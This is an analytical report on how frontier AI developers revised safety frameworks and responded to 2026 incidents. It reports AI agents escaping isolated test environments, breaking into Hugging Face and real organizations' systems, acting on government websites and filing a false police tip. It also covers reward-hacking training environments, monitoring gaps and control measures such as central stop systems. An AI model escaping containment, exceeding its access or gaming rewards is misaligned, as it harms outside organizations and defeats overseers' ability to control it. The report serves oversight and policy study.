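| What happens to the work | Fewer tests and weaker safeguards | Different tests, at least as informative | Little or no change |

Researchers could study timing with public information. For each of the 230 loosened commitments, they could find out when the company released its next major model, then check whether the commitments that would have delayed that model changed first. They would need a comparison group of commitments that were no burden to keep, because companies release models so often that almost any revision comes shortly before a release.

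The effect of a revision on daily work is harder to study, because only the developers have records of which tests they ran, who approved exceptions and how many people worked on each safeguard. An auditor with these records could compare the six months before a revision with the six months after. If a company kept running the same tests after it stopped promising them, the revision changed only the text.

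A law that imposed the same safeguards on every developer would be another test of why companies loosen their commitments. If competition is the main cause, we would expect companies to restore some of their old commitments once their competitors are bound by them too. If they dropped those commitments because they didn't work, we would expect them to object to the law.

A single revision can have more than one explanation. The prospect of losing money on a promise may lead a company to discover that the promise was badly designed, and the company may look less eagerly for flaws in promises that cost it nothing. Competition and profit seem to best explain the changes to the pause pledges and the competitor clauses, while learning probably accounts for many of the technical changes. The xAI case suggests that a framework can be a poor guide to what a company does even before the company revises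 it.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment and its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. Current laws require a justification or a general changelog, and a company can satisfy them with a sentence such as Microsoft's about its update cadence. Under Zhu's proposal, Microsoft's entry might read: "Internal discussion of improvements: from every six months to at least every twelve months. Weakened."

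A duty to list changes would require modest work. For version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic would have needed a list of 86 entries, far shorter than the explanation it published. The duty would make the most difference for xAI, which made 88 material changes across four revisions and explained none of them.

Zhu suggests that a marked-up copy showing every edit would satisfy the duty automatically. Anthropic has published such copies for five of its eight revisions, though not for the largest. These copies don't fully solve the problem, because they show that the wording changed but not what the change means. For version 3.1, Anthropic's copy marked all five material changes, but the company did not publicly state the direction of two of them. A company could also bury an important change among hundreds of trivial edits.

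The duty would have to cover related documents as well. Since May 2026, OpenAI has kept a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements, alongside its main framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. A commitment can look as if it has disappeared when it moves from one document to another, or it can become weaker. Zhu found eight such moves, and developers did not fully identify six of them. Zhu also found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file without changing its version number. In one of them, Meta narrowed its whole framework so that it no longer covered models that merely matched the most advanced ones.

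Developers would still decide which changes are material, so a regulator would have to check some of the lists. The EU's AI Office already receives every update from companies that have signed its code, and could compare the versions itself.

A mandatory list of changes would make it easier to see when companies loosen their commitments, and might make them do so less often. But it would also bring suspicion on good corrections, and people at Anthropic already found suspicion of any loosening a serious obstacle. Companies would also have another reason to keep their promises vague.

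## Changes made after the incidents of 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their model training or testing more than once, sometimes on the day they found a problem. Both companies had thousands of employees by then, and the work they stopped was central to their business. These halts are the strongest evidence against the view that large AI developers are slow to change, though how strong depends on what the companies did after each one.

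### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. One of OpenAI's internal services had failed on July 4, and the company began treating the matter as a security incident the next day, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet.

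It took much longer to restart this work safely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes how staff reviewed the research workloads one by one to decide which could resume. Some needed further changes first. By then the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release (in reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and learns from its scores). Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many workloads involving Astra, the model that OpenAI thought might have Critical cybersecurity abilities.

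OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It did say that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because the 20 percent applies only to the runs being monitored. If those runs used 40 percent of the company's computing power, monitoring them would take another 8 percent.

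OpenAI already had a monitoring system before July, but used it mainly for the work it considered most dangerous. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The August rules required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI was therefore extending and strengthening an existing routine, which is easier than creating a new one.

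### The halt of September 20 to October 1

On September 20, an agent in a training run reached the public internet, which it was not supposed to be able to do. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The company stopped the run about two and a half hours after that, according to 日本時事新聞.

Under the August rules, staff who received a highest-priority alert were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was highest-priority, they took about two hours too long. The new detection system worked as intended, but the staff response apparently did not.

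OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It dates the pause of training and evaluation from September 20 to October 1, but the wider halt probably started a few days later than September 20. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as having "subsequently decided" on the wider halt. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places that decision hours after a September 25 disclosure that agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites during the summer.

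The same week, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company told reporters it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

The September escape came 11 weeks after the July one, although OpenAI had by then spent heavily on isolating its research systems. OpenAI had also written a safety case for the run, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The model did reach the internet, but monitoring caught it and limited the harm. OpenAI had not yet finished rebuilding the isolation meant to prevent the escape.

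### The November rules and the missing framework

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public, and requires the model to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access, and has its strongest models repeatedly try to break through the barriers so that staff can fix the weaknesses they find. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that the company monitors all internal use of its models that involves tools.

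OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output in research within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system works even if a researcher's program has no built-in way to stop, and output also halts if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds cannot be compared directly with the delay of two and a half hours in September, which included the time people needed to decide. OpenAI has not published how much of that delay was technical.

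Safety cases are the least settled part of the new rules. In its guidelines of September 28, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any further large reinforcement learning run, but described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework by mid-November. Its news page, *Safety*, did not list a new version among its latest items on November 10, and OpenAI released the rules of November 18 as a separate document. The old text remained in use. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied it to declare Astra the company's first model with Critical cybersecurity capability.

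OpenAI's practices thus changed within weeks while the text waited.

### Anthropic's rebuilding in April

Anthropic made a costly change before any of the summer's incidents came to light. By spring 2026, its staff were producing training environments (the simulated tasks models practice on) faster than they could check them. Some environments rewarded cheating, and others were broken. In some runs, the company had also accidentally trained models on their written reasoning, which could teach them to hide it.

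In April, Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the software and the review process behind them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use. Each affected environment had to be fixed and recertified before it could return to training.

The same month, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, equal to about 3 percent of its September staff. It paused most new product features and gave each team strict criteria to meet before returning to its old work. Most teams had met them by early summer.

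Anthropic's effort resembles Microsoft's halt of Windows development in 2002, except that no public embarrassment came first. Anthropic acted on problems it had found through its own checks and on the growing abilities of its Mythos models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that large companies reform only after a crisis. But the effort overlooked the company's evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran, and the summer's incidents happened there. Even in the rebuilt review process, some human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

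Anthropic suspects that the April rebuild prevented worse incidents. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model was much more willing to do harm to complete a task than the company's released models. The experiment supports the reason for the rebuild, though it can't show how many real incidents the rebuild prevented.

### Anthropic's halts from July to November

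OpenAI disclosed its breach on July 21, which prompted Anthropic to begin searching the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations two days later. That same day, Anthropic found signs that its models had reached the internet and stopped all of the evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations.

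Anthropic also paused the riskier training environments for its unreleased models for several weeks. It used the time to build a classifier that watches for attempts to leave a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person. By August 31, evaluations and most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better classifier.

The company sounded less concerned in public. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic argued in August that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. That position could be consistent with pausing selected environments, but readers learned about the partial pause only at the end of the month.

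On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The company judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its August practices had still allowed it for evaluations that needed it. In one case, in July, Claude had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *Fortune*'s *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable".

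On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported the other main measure, a pause on general release of new advanced models. Anthropic plans to lift the pause once its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

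The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, at most about 7 percent of its length, because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and does not cover the pause on releases, which may cost Anthropic far more in lost sales. If the estimate is roughly right, even a long halt of one activity can leave a company's overall progress almost unchanged, and the company may find it easy to halt because it gives up little.

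### How long problems went unnoticed

The time in which a faulty arrangement can do harm has three parts:

total time = time to notice + time to decide + time to stop

| Event | Time to notice | Time to decide and stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, intrusions during evaluations | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Less than a day |
| Anthropic, false police tip | About two months, including the time to report it | The action was already over |
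| OpenAI, training run of September 20 | Up to 15 minutes | About two and a half hours |

In the first case, even if the company had stopped its evaluations instantly, it would have shortened the total by only about 1 percent. A faster stop helps only a company that notices problems quickly, as OpenAI did in September.

Anthropic had the records of its evaluations all along. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Checking samples can work well for common faults and still miss rare, serious ones. Of the 141,006 runs Anthropic searched in July, six were involved in the three incidents. A random sample of 1 percent of the runs would have had a 6 percent chance of including at least one of the six, and a sample of 10 percent would have had a 47 percent chance.

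These cases suggest that growth may delay the discovery of a problem as well as the response to it, because a larger developer runs too many tests, with too many partners, for people to read all the results. AI monitors can speed up discovery, but they have drawbacks and help only if people believe their reports.

### Stopping an activity and changing a routine

Changing a routine takes more work than stopping an activity, because people have to agree on a new method, build it and keep using it when they are busy. A new security standard can also set off a chain of changes in workloads that met the old one.

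The table compares the main changes of 2026. Its last column covers the period up to early December.

| Change | Trigger | From warning to action | Known cost | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, training environments, April | Its own checks fell behind | Unclear; the strain had built up by spring | About a month without changes to environments | New specification and certification |
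| OpenAI, July and August | Breach of Hugging Face; Astra's abilities | Immediate for the first halt; six weeks to announce wider monitoring | Two weeks of some training; about 20 percent extra on monitored inference | Monitoring, later extended |
| Anthropic, evaluations and training, July and August | OpenAI's disclosure | Two days | Several weeks of riskier training | Classifiers and rules for partners |
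| OpenAI, September and October | Agent reached the internet | Hours for one run; probably days for the rest | Up to 11 days of training and evaluation | Offline training, central stop, stage reviews |
| Anthropic, internet access, October | Unintended actions on real websites | About two months in one case | Unknown | A suspension with no announced end |
| Anthropic, pretraining and releases, November | No single incident | Not applicable | At least six weeks before pretraining | Temporary by design |

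This record could mean that size helps a developer make changes. A large developer can move 150 engineers without closing a product, or spend a fifth more on monitored computing. It also has people with the authority to stop everyone else. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. In the car industry, changing position was also less dangerous for the very largest companies than for medium-sized ones.

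However, authority and size are separate factors. The founder of a company with 40 employees can stop its training in person, while OpenAI had to build a special system to stop training across its research computers. No small developer in the record faced a similar incident, so nobody can say whether their size made Anthropic and OpenAI act faster or slower.

The other reading is that companies halt easily, rebuild slowly, and therefore wait for a crisis. The evidence fits the first two parts well. Both companies stopped some work within a day of finding a problem, but weeks later neither had brought all of its training up to the new standard, and OpenAI's isolation failed again in September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) around the start of September that the slowdowns were "ad hoc" and that serious preventive controls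 still seemed to be missing. OpenAI's later rules address some of this criticism, but they do not make the timing of pauses predictable.

Whether a change counts as slow also depends on the comparison. OpenAI went from the July incident to its stage reviews in about four and a half months, while Microsoft needed two and a half years to make its security process mandatory. But Microsoft's process covered nearly all of its software and OpenAI's covers its most advanced models, so the tasks differed in size. OpenAI's reviews, announced in November, may also take much longer to become routine.

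The claim that developers change only after a crisis is only partly right. It fits OpenAI, whose two halts each followed an escape. It does not fit Anthropic's April rebuild or November delay, unless a year of growing alarm across the industry counts as one long crisis. Anthropic did, however, fix the area it had overlooked only after an incident. A developer may need a crisis only to notice problems in areas it isn't already watching.

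The two readings are also compatible, because money and central authority could speed up both halting and rebuilding while leaving rebuilding far slower than halting. Gilbert's finding that a threat frees up money but makes methods more rigid also suggests that some of the new spending may pay for more monitoring of the old way of training models.

### What to observe in 2027

There were so many incidents in 2026 that almost any change came soon after one. A year with fewer incidents would better show what the companies do when nobody is alarmed.

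| Observation in 2027 | If size and authority make change quick | If halting is easy and rebuilding slow |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of major safety changes | Spread through the year | Concentrated in the weeks after incidents |
| Restart after a halt | All work meets the new standard within weeks | Some work runs for months under exemptions |
| Monitoring after six months without an incident | Coverage and spending keep up with the models | Coverage shrinks, or staff dismiss more alerts |
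| Repeated incidents | New causes | The same causes |
| Smaller developers after a similar incident | They rebuild more slowly | They halt just as fast and rebuild no more slowly |

For the first row, researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as a major change and how long after an incident a change still counts as a response. Suppose they choose four weeks, the two companies make 12 major changes in 2027, and the four-week periods after incidents cover a quarter of the year. If incidents made no difference, about three of the changes would fall in those periods. There would be only about a 1 percent chance of seven or more, so that result would be good evidence that change follows incidents. It would not show that the changes depended on the incidents, because some might already have been under way.

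Two early tests of these changes have approximate dates. Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model in January, and it could publish which security and alignment work it finished during the delay. If it starts on schedule with the work incomplete, the delay will have done little more than postpone training. When OpenAI's rewritten framework comes out, readers can compare it with the company's November practices. OpenAI would find it harder to drop those practices quietly if the framework made them commitments, whereas describing them as current practice would leave it free to stop.

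Most of the other observations require internal records, such as the share of alerts that staff dismissed and the number of workloads with exemptions. Outsiders may get better access to these. OpenAI announced on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. If the four organizations return after several quiet months and can publish what they find, they could report whether staff still respond to an alert as quickly as in September.
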